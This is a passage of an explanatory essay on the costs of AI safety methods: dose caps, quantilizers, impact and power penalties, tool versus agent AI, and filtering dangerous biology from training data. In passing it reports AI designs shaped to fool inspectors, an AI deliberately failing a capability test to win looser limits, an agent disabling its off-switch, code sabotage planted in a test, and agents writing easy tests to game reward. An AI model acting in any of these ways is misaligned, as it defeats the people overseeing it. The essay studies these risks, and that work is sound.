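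These figures can mislead because they are shares of each tool's mistakes. In the referral letters, 89 of 500 sampled mistakes by the language model Llama 3.3 changed something relevant, compared with 14 of 500 for a combination of two older tools. But Llama made about 2,400 mistakes overall, and the older tools about 29,600. If the samples are typical, Llama made roughly 430 harmful deletions and the older tools about 830. Deleting a test result that was misclassified as a phone number protects nobody, so none of this loss is inherent to redaction.

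### Keeping an AI ignorant of people

Redaction usually hides particular people from a system. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar (then at DeepMind) and Scott Garrabrant (then at MIRI, an AI alignment research institute), considers hiding people in general. It recommends more work on making advanced AI safe without human models, meaning anything in the system that represents how people think, behave or judge.

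The main example is an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. Planners inspect its design before building anything. Suppose half of the AI's designs are bad, and the planners approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design then has about a 95% chance of being good. But if the AI has learned what the planners look for and shapes its designs to please them, its bad designs might pass as often as its good ones. An approved design would then have only a 50% chance of being good, the same as before inspection.

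The AI's ignorance doesn't make the inspection completely independent. If the planners reject a design, adjust the AI and try again, they may eventually select a design that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from an AI that optimises for approval directly.

An AI that knows little about people would also find it harder to manipulate them or to guess which security flaws they will overlook. Its programmers' mistakes might do less harm too. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences will try to frustrate them. *Thoughts on Human Models* also raises the worry that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

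The loss is severe, because most information about what is useful comes from people. The transport AI could minimise travel times between points on a map, but it would have no information about passengers avoiding a badly lit station at night, and it couldn't learn from their complaints what it had misunderstood. People would have to turn each wish into a precise task without its help, as they must for the theorem oracle. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, and point out that such specifications usually omit something people care about.

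Some technical work survives redaction. Suggested examples include theorem proving and manufacturing objects with atomic precision. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already does valuable work without information about what anybody wants. People still have to decide what to do with the results, and powerful technology doesn't ensure that they decide well.

Even these tasks contain traces of people. A set of puzzles reveals something about whoever designed it, much as a hospital note without a name reveals something about the patient. If people judge each step of the AI's reasoning during training, it can learn more about them from their judgements. Developers could avoid much of this by scoring only the final results, but they would lose a way to catch bad reasoning before it produces a bad result. An opponent of the proposal can reasonably argue that this oversight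 matters more than keeping the AI ignorant of people.

A developer who gave up human text would probably also fall behind competitors who didn't. Today's leading language models learned to reason largely from text that people wrote. An AI trained in simulated worlds, as Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, might know far less about people, but it would have to learn general reasoning some other way.

A defender can reply that partial ignorance still helps. Inspectors might be able to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, even if they can't tell whether its thoughts about people are helpful or manipulative. An AI restricted to physics would be easier to check, which seems a good reason to keep knowledge of people out of an AI that designs batteries. This restriction doesn't help with an AI that explains a diagnosis to a frightened patient, because the AI could also use whatever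 it knows about reassuring her to mislead her.

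## Limiting how strongly a system may act

An AI that knows how to reassure a frightened patient can also mislead her, but a hospital can limit what the AI does. It might let the AI choose drug doses only up to a fixed maximum. The limit prevents some overdoses, but it also rules out the larger doses that a few patients need.

### A maximum dose

Economists call this kind of problem delegation, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI. Suppose the right dose for a patient, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the AI can see θ, and it prefers to give θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias towards overprescribing. The hospital's loss is the squared distance between the actual dose and the right one.

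If the AI chooses freely, every dose is too high by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the hospital gives everyone the same dose, the best dose is ½, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Full discretion is therefore better than a fixed dose when *b* is below about 0.29.

A cap *c* lies between these extremes. The AI gives θ + *b* when that is below the cap, and otherwise gives *c*. For any cap of at least *b*, the average loss is

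*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3

The first term comes from patients whose dose the cap doesn't affect, and the second from everyone else. For a bias of up to ½, the loss is lowest at *c* = 1 − *b*, where it equals *b*² − 4*b*³/3. That cap affects patients whose right dose is between 1 − 2*b* and 1, and it equals their average right dose.

| Bias *b* | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with one dose for all |
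|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

A tighter cap discards more of the AI's information about patients. If the bias is 0.1 and a cautious hospital sets the cap at 0.5, 60% of patients get the same dose whatever they need. The loss is 0.046, more than four times the loss with no cap. With a bias of 0.4, even the best cap gives 80% of patients the same dose, so the hospital gains little from the AI's information.

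The hospital also has to know the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the best single cap is about 0.72 and the average loss is 0.044. Finding out the bias before setting the cap would reduce the average loss to 0.037.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide an ability but can't fake one. Under that assumption, whether it helps to test the AI before setting its cap depends on how bias varies with capability. If more capable AIs are less biased, the hospital can safely give looser caps to those that do well on the test. If more capable AIs are more biased, the hospital would like to give them tighter caps, but a capable AI could then deliberately fail the test to get a looser one. In that case the hospital can do no better than give every AI the same cap, so the test doesn't help.

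Some of the loss comes from using a cap rather than a penalty. If the hospital knows the bias *b* and can charge the AI a penalty of 2*b* per unit of dose, the AI maximises −(*a* − θ − *b*)² − 2*ba*, where *a* is the dose it gives. The maximum is at *a* = θ, so every patient gets the right dose. The coupling in this example is therefore avoidable, but only if the hospital measures the bias exactly and the AI responds to the penalty as intended.

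### Sampling instead of maximising

The AI's error in the dosing example is the same size however capable the AI is, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that errors in an AI's goal usually become more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable. Human preferences are too complex to write down, so an AI scored on outcomes pursues an approximation of them. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs an energy grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, but a superintelligent agent could find extreme ways to improve its score at the expense of whatever the score leaves out.

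Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A developer still has to find that amount, which leaves the AI capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to be dangerous.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit optimisation without limiting the AI's intelligence. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution the designer trusts, such as how often a human professional would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that a quantilizer with *q* = 1 imitates the professional, and one with *q* close to 0 picks the highest-scoring action the professional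 might ever take.

A short proof shows how much this limits rare outcomes. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The top fraction has a total base probability of *q*, so the quantilizer divides the probability of each action in it by *q* to make the total 1. It never takes the other actions. (If actions tie at the boundary, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.) So *Q*(*a*) is at most *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action. Now take any outcome *o* that has probability *p* when actions come from the base distribution. Its probability under the quantilizer is

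Σ *Q*(*a*) P(*o* | *a*) ≤ Σ [*D*(*a*)/*q*] P(*o* | *a*) = *p*/*q*

With *q* = 0.01, a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. A maximiser might cause it every time if the action that leads to it has the highest score.

The proof applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. If human scientists would propose a particular brilliant cure once in a billion attempts, the quantilizer would propose it at most once in ten million. It can reliably match a professional's better work, but it can't reliably produce ideas that professionals almost never have. A safeguard that relies only on base probabilities can't limit disastrous plans without also limiting brilliant ones, because the two may be equally rare.

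### Choosing how far to go

Lowering *q* raises the average score, but usually by less and less, while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/*q*. For example, suppose a quantilizer chooses among the trades a human trader might make. The measured profits follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of £1,000. The trades also have hidden costs, such as a small risk of setting off a market crash, which average £10 per trade when the human chooses.

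| *q* | Average measured profit | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | £10 | −£10 |
| 0.1 | £1,755 | £100 | £1,655 |
| 0.01 | £2,665 | £1,000 | £1,665 |
| 0.001 | £3,367 | £10,000 | −£6,633 |

These guarantees assume that trades have no hidden benefits. *When to use quantilization* points out that the AI must also avoid making huge benefits less frequent when the score doesn't measure them. If human traders occasionally prevent a crash by making an unprofitable trade, a quantilizer might not make such trades. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

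Carey also ran early experiments on three simple control tasks and games in which the AI received a misleading score. Quantilizers outperformed AIs trained to maximise that score in all three. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one, and only with *q* = 0.01, so most of the benefit came from staying close to human behaviour.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected any particular apple. The difficulty is finding a heap known to be mostly good.

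An obvious choice is a model trained to imitate people. The *p*/*q* bound then depends on how often the imitation would cause a disaster, rather than how often people would. If a person would cause some disaster once in a billion times but the imitation would cause it once in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause it up to 1% of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) similarly concludes that, in a related method, using a penalty to keep an AI close to an imitation of a trusted policy doesn't guarantee that the AI stays close to the policy itself.

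That penalty uses KL divergence, which divides the AI's probability of taking an action by the base model's, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the actions the AI takes. Developers often use it when they train language models on human feedback. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay low even when the AI makes rare but extreme departures from the base model. For example, an AI might copy its base model 99% of the time and otherwise take a dangerous action whose base probability is one in a billion. Its divergence is only about 0.15, compared with 4.6 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, yet it takes the dangerous action 100,000 times as often as the quantilizer could. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) warns that this kind of penalty can fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Capping the reward prevents that failure.

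Quantilizers have their own trouble with repeated decisions, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges. An agent that picks from its top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times more likely. Picking once from the top 10% of complete plans limits the increase to a factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps, and shows that the computation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

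Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a general safeguard because restricting all of an agent's planning would reduce performance too much. It is more favourable towards limiting how far ahead the agent is trained to plan. For example, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. If its reward for the tests depends on whether the program later passes, it can learn to write easy tests. A developer can instead base that reward only on whether a supervisor approves of the tests. This doesn't limit how hard the agent can work on each step, but the developer needs a supervisor who can recognise a good step before seeing the result.

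### Charging for impact

Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink and should then stop, rather than fill the galaxies with pink cars. A quantilizer might stop at one car because people don't usually fill galaxies with cars. An impact penalty aims for the same result by lowering the AI's score for everything else it changes. Naiff and Goel (2023) sum up this aim in *Low-impact agency* as "do nothing else", but add that it is hard to express formally.

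Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI the goal of maximising

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on *u*, so that no success at the task can outweigh an unlimited impact. They define *R* by comparing the world with one in which a chance fault stopped the AI from ever switching on. One version lists billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and measures how much the AI changes their probabilities. An AI that took over the world could hardly avoid changing some of them.

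Probabilities matter here because any action can have large effects by accident. The AI's choice of breakfast could change a fickle voter's mind and decide a close election. That shouldn't count against the AI if nobody could have predicted it.

Setting μ is harder. The designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting, since even the news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy and later AI research.

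The most serious objection is that large benefits are large impacts. Curing cancer would change hospital budgets, pensions and the size of the population. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI with a general impact penalty would refuse to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the planet would be a large impact.

One proposed solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice works out the horizontal coordinate, and her penalty counts only what would happen if Bob were switched off. The laser would then miss regardless of her answer, so her answer would have almost no impact. Bob works out the vertical coordinate, assuming Alice is off. Together they hit the asteroid, but neither has an incentive to do anything else of consequence.

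This works only if the AIs can't see each other. If they noticed each other, they would be acting on an assumption they knew to be false, and Armstrong and Levinstein don't know what the AIs would do then. The people in the story also have a laser already and know what to point it at. Splitting "cure cancer" into two harmless halves would be harder.

### Charging for power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes what the agent could achieve afterwards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

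*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

where *R* is the reward for its real task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a warehouse robot has three extra goals and could score 10 on each if it did nothing now. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck, lowers two of these values by 3 each. The total change is 6 out of 30, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.13. Picking up a master key raises all three values by 6 each, and the penalty is 0.40 because gaining power counts as well as doing damage.

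Turner and colleagues penalised gains in what an agent could achieve, as well as losses, for a practical reason. In one of their five small grid-based games, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch. Disabling the switch increased what the agent could achieve, so a version that penalised only losses disabled it. An agent that used the full method and could plan nine steps ahead avoided the bad side effect in all five games, while an ordinary agent failed three. Five random goals were enough to make a simpler version of the method behave cautiously in one of the games.

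In most of the games, reaching the target ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn anything on its extra goals. Finishing therefore earned a reward of 1 but incurred a penalty of λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) also notes that penalising gains as well as losses makes it harder for an agent to make desirable changes.

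*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random goal was enough in larger environments, with modest overhead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be small language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for a proposed action and for a cautious default. A simple rule strengthens the penalty after a harmful action and weakens it slightly after a harmless one, until harm occurs at about the rate the designer has chosen.

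They tried this on a text-based adventure game in which players can lie, steal or hurt people to get ahead.

| Setting | Avoidable ethical violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Each figure is an average of ten runs, and the rewards varied a lot between runs. Still, removing the first 40% or so of the violations apparently didn't reduce the reward, while removing all of them reduced it by about a third.

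The loss was larger in a coding test, where the researchers had secretly told a strong model to sabotage about half of its most thorough solutions. With no oversight, it solved 29% of the problems, but 55% of its chosen solutions contained sabotage. With a target of 5%, it solved 14.3%, barely more than the 12% it solved by always submitting its least thorough attempt. Overseers who were better at spotting sabotage could have let more of the good solutions through, so some of this loss was avoidable.

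Adjusting the penalty after each failure suits frequent, small harms. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because the first one may leave no chance to adjust.

### Can a penalty on power allow large benefits?

A penalty on power might answer the objection about curing cancer. An AI that sends doctors the formula for a cure and then stops could change the world enormously while gaining little power, whereas one that takes over a drug company to make the cure would gain a lot. Most plans for doing enormous harm probably involve acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, so penalising those steps should prevent more harm than benefit.

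But some useful tasks also require the agent to gain power. A robot can't repair a roof without fetching a ladder, and the ladder also lets it reach the upstairs windows. If the designer weakens the penalty for gaining power enough to allow this, the robot can also gain the same amount of power in other ways. Some harmful acts involve no gain in power. An AI that sends doctors a formula with a deadly side effect gains no more power than one that sends a real cure.

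The penalty's effect also depends on the choice of extra goals. Turner and colleagues used random goals that depended on everything in the game, so the penalty discouraged both moving crates into corners and disabling the off-switch. In the real world, goals that broad might also penalise the changes that a cure would bring. Goals that track only the agent's money, access and ability to keep running could allow some large benefits of this kind, but they would give the agent less reason to avoid ordinary side effects, such as breaking a vase.

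### Tools and agents

The simplest way to limit an AI's actions is to let only people act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI", which would work like a map program that suggests a route and leaves the driving to its user. Tool AI is broader than an oracle, since it can draw up plans and display data as well as answer questions.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools would lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. Having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a firm that removes the person can undercut one that doesn't. Trading programs already make decisions in fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve them.

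Branwen's other reason is that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and what to calculate next will learn more than one that must work with whatever it receives. If so, taking away an AI's ability to act makes even its advice worse. This argument seems weaker as a case for letting AI act in the outside world, because a system can do many of these things inside a sandbox. For example, it can test its code there, though it can't run a clinical trial.

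In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, such as translating, designing or testing. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do anything a general agent could, so society could have the benefits of superintelligence without building one system that pursues long-term goals of its own. Drexler still expected agents to be useful for limited jobs with limited resources.

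Branwen was right about the demand for agents. Bergemann and colleagues describe AI systems that already run code, manage inboxes and place trades. Drexler's picture also fits some of this, since people usually give these agents a particular job. But one general model often does many jobs, whereas Drexler pictured them divided among specialised services.

Separate services also don't remove the economic pressure that Branwen described, because a company can save time by connecting them. For example, a pharmacy might use one service to forecast demand, another to order drugs and a third to pay for them. The services are tools if a pharmacist checks each forecast before any order goes out, but if the pharmacy connects them directly, they act together much like an agent, and a bad forecast can lead straight to a bad purchase. Keeping the services separate is still useful, because the payment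 service can have its own spending limit, which holds however wrong the forecast is. But when the pharmacy really needs an unusually large order, as in an epidemic, it has to wait until somebody raises the limit.

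## Leaving dangerous material out of training data

Someone can run an open-weight model without the software that enforces a spending limit, so the developer may want a model that never learned anything dangerous. The most direct way to get one is to remove dangerous material from the training data before pretraining.

The developer defines the domain to remove, then classifies every document, or every word, as inside or outside it. The developer removes whatever is inside, trains the model on the rest, and tests it both on the removed domain and on everything else. How much usefulness the model loses depends mostly on the definition, which determines how much legitimate work falls inside the domain.

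### Choosing what to remove

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. To avoid handling truly dangerous information, they used a stand-in called WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology with both legitimate and harmful uses. The questions come with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

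A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from the first group of papers. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms as suspicious. In the fuller version of the filter, a small classifier then estimated the probability that each flagged document belonged to the domain. This added less than 1% to the computing required for training, because more than 90% of documents never reached the classifier.

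In a test, the word list flagged 98% of the documents that belonged to the domain, but it also flagged so much harmless text that only 44% of the flagged documents belonged. That share was probably lower on ordinary web pages, where documents from the domain are much rarer than they were in the test.

The list flagged 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the main training data, but the classifier gave only 0.94% a better than even chance of belonging to the domain. A developer who used the list alone would discard roughly 31 million documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to reduce the number of harmless documents removed.

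### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They used the same total amount of text for each model, so the filtered models were not at a disadvantage from training on less text.

Testing them was hard because some multiple-choice questions can be answered without the relevant knowledge. A model that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

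| Filter | Dual-use biology, multiple choice | Dual-use biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the models' scores to the level of random guessing on the second test, but not on the first. It did not visibly harm general ability. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one test, which asks for the final word of a passage, and may well be due to chance.

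These models were weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one scored only 11 percentage points better than guessing on the second test, so filtering had little knowledge to keep out. The general tests are also a poor measure of virology knowledge, where one would expect the loss.

The researchers also added false information about the removed subjects to the training data, hoping to lower the filtered models' scores further. This often raised the scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology, even when it was wrong, helped the models pick out plausible answers.

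### Retraining and open books

Filtering held up unusually well when the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after pretraining, typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid a leading earlier safeguard.

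A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding the older safeguard to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and having the information in the prompt.

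How much this weakness matters depends on the user. Somebody who can find the right paper can usually read it without a model's help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a model on its own servers could even make use of the weakness by connecting the filtered model to a library of dual-use papers only when a trusted researcher is using it. The researcher would then recover some of the usefulness lost to filtering. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because people who download the model can connect it to whatever documents they have.

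Filtering also seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, as Bengio and colleagues report. Models trained on data without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, whereas technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents.

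### Removing words instead of documents

A long article about growing vegetables indoors may contain one sentence about *E. coli*. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the gardening advice with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology, a demanding test because the two subjects are closely related.

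The study used two methods to filter medical tokens. In the first, the model reads the tokens as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. The second also replaces the tokens with a neutral marker, so the model never sees them. The classifier that identifies medical tokens considers the words on both sides of each one, because "virus" might belong to medicine or to computer security.

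Rathi and Radford varied how much training data they removed from models of 521 million parameters, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did. A more precise filter therefore avoids part of the damage that document filters cause.

The difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model replied that they "are a type of bacteria". Scores in biology fell slightly under token filtering,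 and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change.

Up to this size, unfiltered models improved at medicine much faster than filtered ones as they grew, so larger filtered models did not close the gap by working out the missing medicine from everything else they had read. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in far larger models, which might learn a lot from the few medical passages that a filter misses.

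When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in classifier errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a large enough model can learn the permitted subjects from what is left. But removing more text also makes the model somewhat worse at those subjects.

A model trained without material on a subject might also fail to recognise when to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

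Medicine was only a stand-in for something dangerous, but it makes the drawback of filtering easy to see. A model that knows nothing about medicine can't help a poisoner choose a drug or tell a parent whether a child's red eye needs a doctor. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" and acknowledge it is hard to get right for dual-use information.

### Why Evo 2 never saw human viruses

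Developers of biology models have already released filtered models to the public. These models learn from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of building block, so a model can learn to predict the missing pieces of either. The patterns it learns help it propose new sequences or judge whether a mutation is harmful.

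Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, was trained on more than nine trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which include all animals and plants. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) attributes the exclusion to ethical and safety risks. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers' explanation that they didn't want an openly shared model to spread the ability to design "pathogenic human viruses". Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so its developers could not rely on refusals or on a filter around it.

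The Evo 2 team preserved a valuable use by keeping bacteriophages, the viruses that infect only bacteria, in the training data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress report from March 2026, describes how the team trained the model further on bacteriophage genomes and asked it for new ones. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 reproduced and attacked the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The same report calls the model's attempts at proteins from dangerous human viruses "effectively random".

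That is good evidence that Evo 2 is bad at human viruses, but it doesn't show how much worse the filter made it. Measuring that requires comparing Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

### A clean cut

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such pairs in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the data. Narrower filters removed only the proteins of some viruses, such as those that infect humans.

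The most informative test measured how well the model predicts the effects of mutations. Laboratories have measured how well thousands of altered versions of a protein work, and a good model should rank those versions in about the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a model with 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation across 31 viral experiments by 0.124, but barely changed the average across 186 experiments on other proteins.

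The filter also removed most of the benefit of increasing model size on viral proteins, but almost none of it on other proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it, 36% as much. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it. In another test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model did slightly better on non-viral proteins than the unfiltered model of the same size.

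The correlation fell by 0.124 on average, but the drop varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342. This was the only family in which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop. The filter made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. ESM-2 is poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models, and removing data can only take away an ability the model would otherwise have had. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind and measured ability rather than danger.

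### Vaccines and gene therapy

The filter separates viral proteins from other proteins very well, but that doesn't mean it can separate harmful work from useful work, because much of medicine deals with viruses and some of it uses them.

Vaccines are the obvious example. A vaccine exposes the immune system to part of a virus, and its designers have to choose a part that will stay stable and that the virus can't easily change. Predicting the effects of mutations helps with both. Black and colleagues warn, without measuring the effect, that limiting what models can do with viruses may slow vaccine design, a delay that would matter most in an epidemic.

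Public health laboratories also need to identify unfamiliar viruses and predict which hosts they infect. In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 models on tasks like these and found that the variety of species in the training data mattered more than the model's size. They trained a small model on more diverse data, and it did 67.5% better than the original version. A laboratory therefore probably can't make up for viruses missing from the training data by using a bigger model.

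Gene therapy is a less obvious loss. To treat an inherited disease, doctors may need to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, which viruses are good at entering. According to *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a leading carrier is the adeno-associated virus, or AAV, which doctors use against inherited blindness, haemophilia and muscular dystrophy. Its protein shell determines which cells it reaches. Changing the shell is difficult because a mutation that improves delivery, or hides the virus from the immune system, may also stop the shell from assembling. Researchers have begun to use protein models to design new AAV shells, as in *Reinforcement-guided generative protein language models enable de novo design* (2026).

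Evo 2 can still help with the other half of the job. Arc Institute suggests using it to design a genetic switch that turns a therapy on only in neurons or only in liver cells. The switch is human DNA, or resembles it, and the developers kept human DNA in the training data. They removed viruses that infect human cells, including the kind that supplies the shell that carries the switch.

Filters on ordinary text have the same problem. One of the six subjects in WMDP-Bio is research on viral carriers for genes, such as AAV. A random sample of 100 terms from O'Brien and colleagues' word list includes three AAV variants and "inactivated vaccine". A paper about curing blindness with AAV could easily contain two listed terms, which is enough for the word list alone to remove it.

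This work is reasonably treated as sensitive because, as Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI and biosecurity*, a model that can design a harmless virus for gene therapy could also design a more dangerous one that evades immunity from vaccines. Evading the immune system is a goal in both cases. A filter can check only the sequence, which is the same whether the reader is a doctor or an attacker, so the filter fails the recognition test.

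### How much of the loss a finer filter could avoid

Some of the damage to gene therapy looks avoidable. AAV isn't known to cause any disease, so a developer could keep its proteins in the training data while leaving out those of dangerous viruses. This would be pointless if a model could learn about the dangerous viruses from AAV, but Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that such transfer is limited. When they removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, performance fell mostly on those families. Their models needed data from a particular family to perform well on it.

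Narrow filters can also achieve much of the effect of wide ones while removing far less data. At the same model size, filtering out only human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the data. The widest filter removed 42 times as much, but the increase in the model's errors on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

Useful and dangerous knowledge are much harder to separate in vaccine work. A team developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus needs a model with knowledge of that virus, and so does someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Keeping data on harmless viruses doesn't help the team much. If everyone gets the same model, and its knowledge of the dangerous virus has to come from training data on that virus, any choice of data that helps the team also helps the attacker.

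Other tools may reduce the practical loss. Black and colleagues tested how well several models could predict which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Evo 2 did no better than guessing. After further training on other human viruses it reached 0.59, while a specialised tool reached 0.8. A vaccine designer who has the specialised tool loses little if Evo 2 performs poorly on viruses. But filtering Evo 2's training data can't prevent harm that somebody could do with the specialised tool.

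### Eighty dollars

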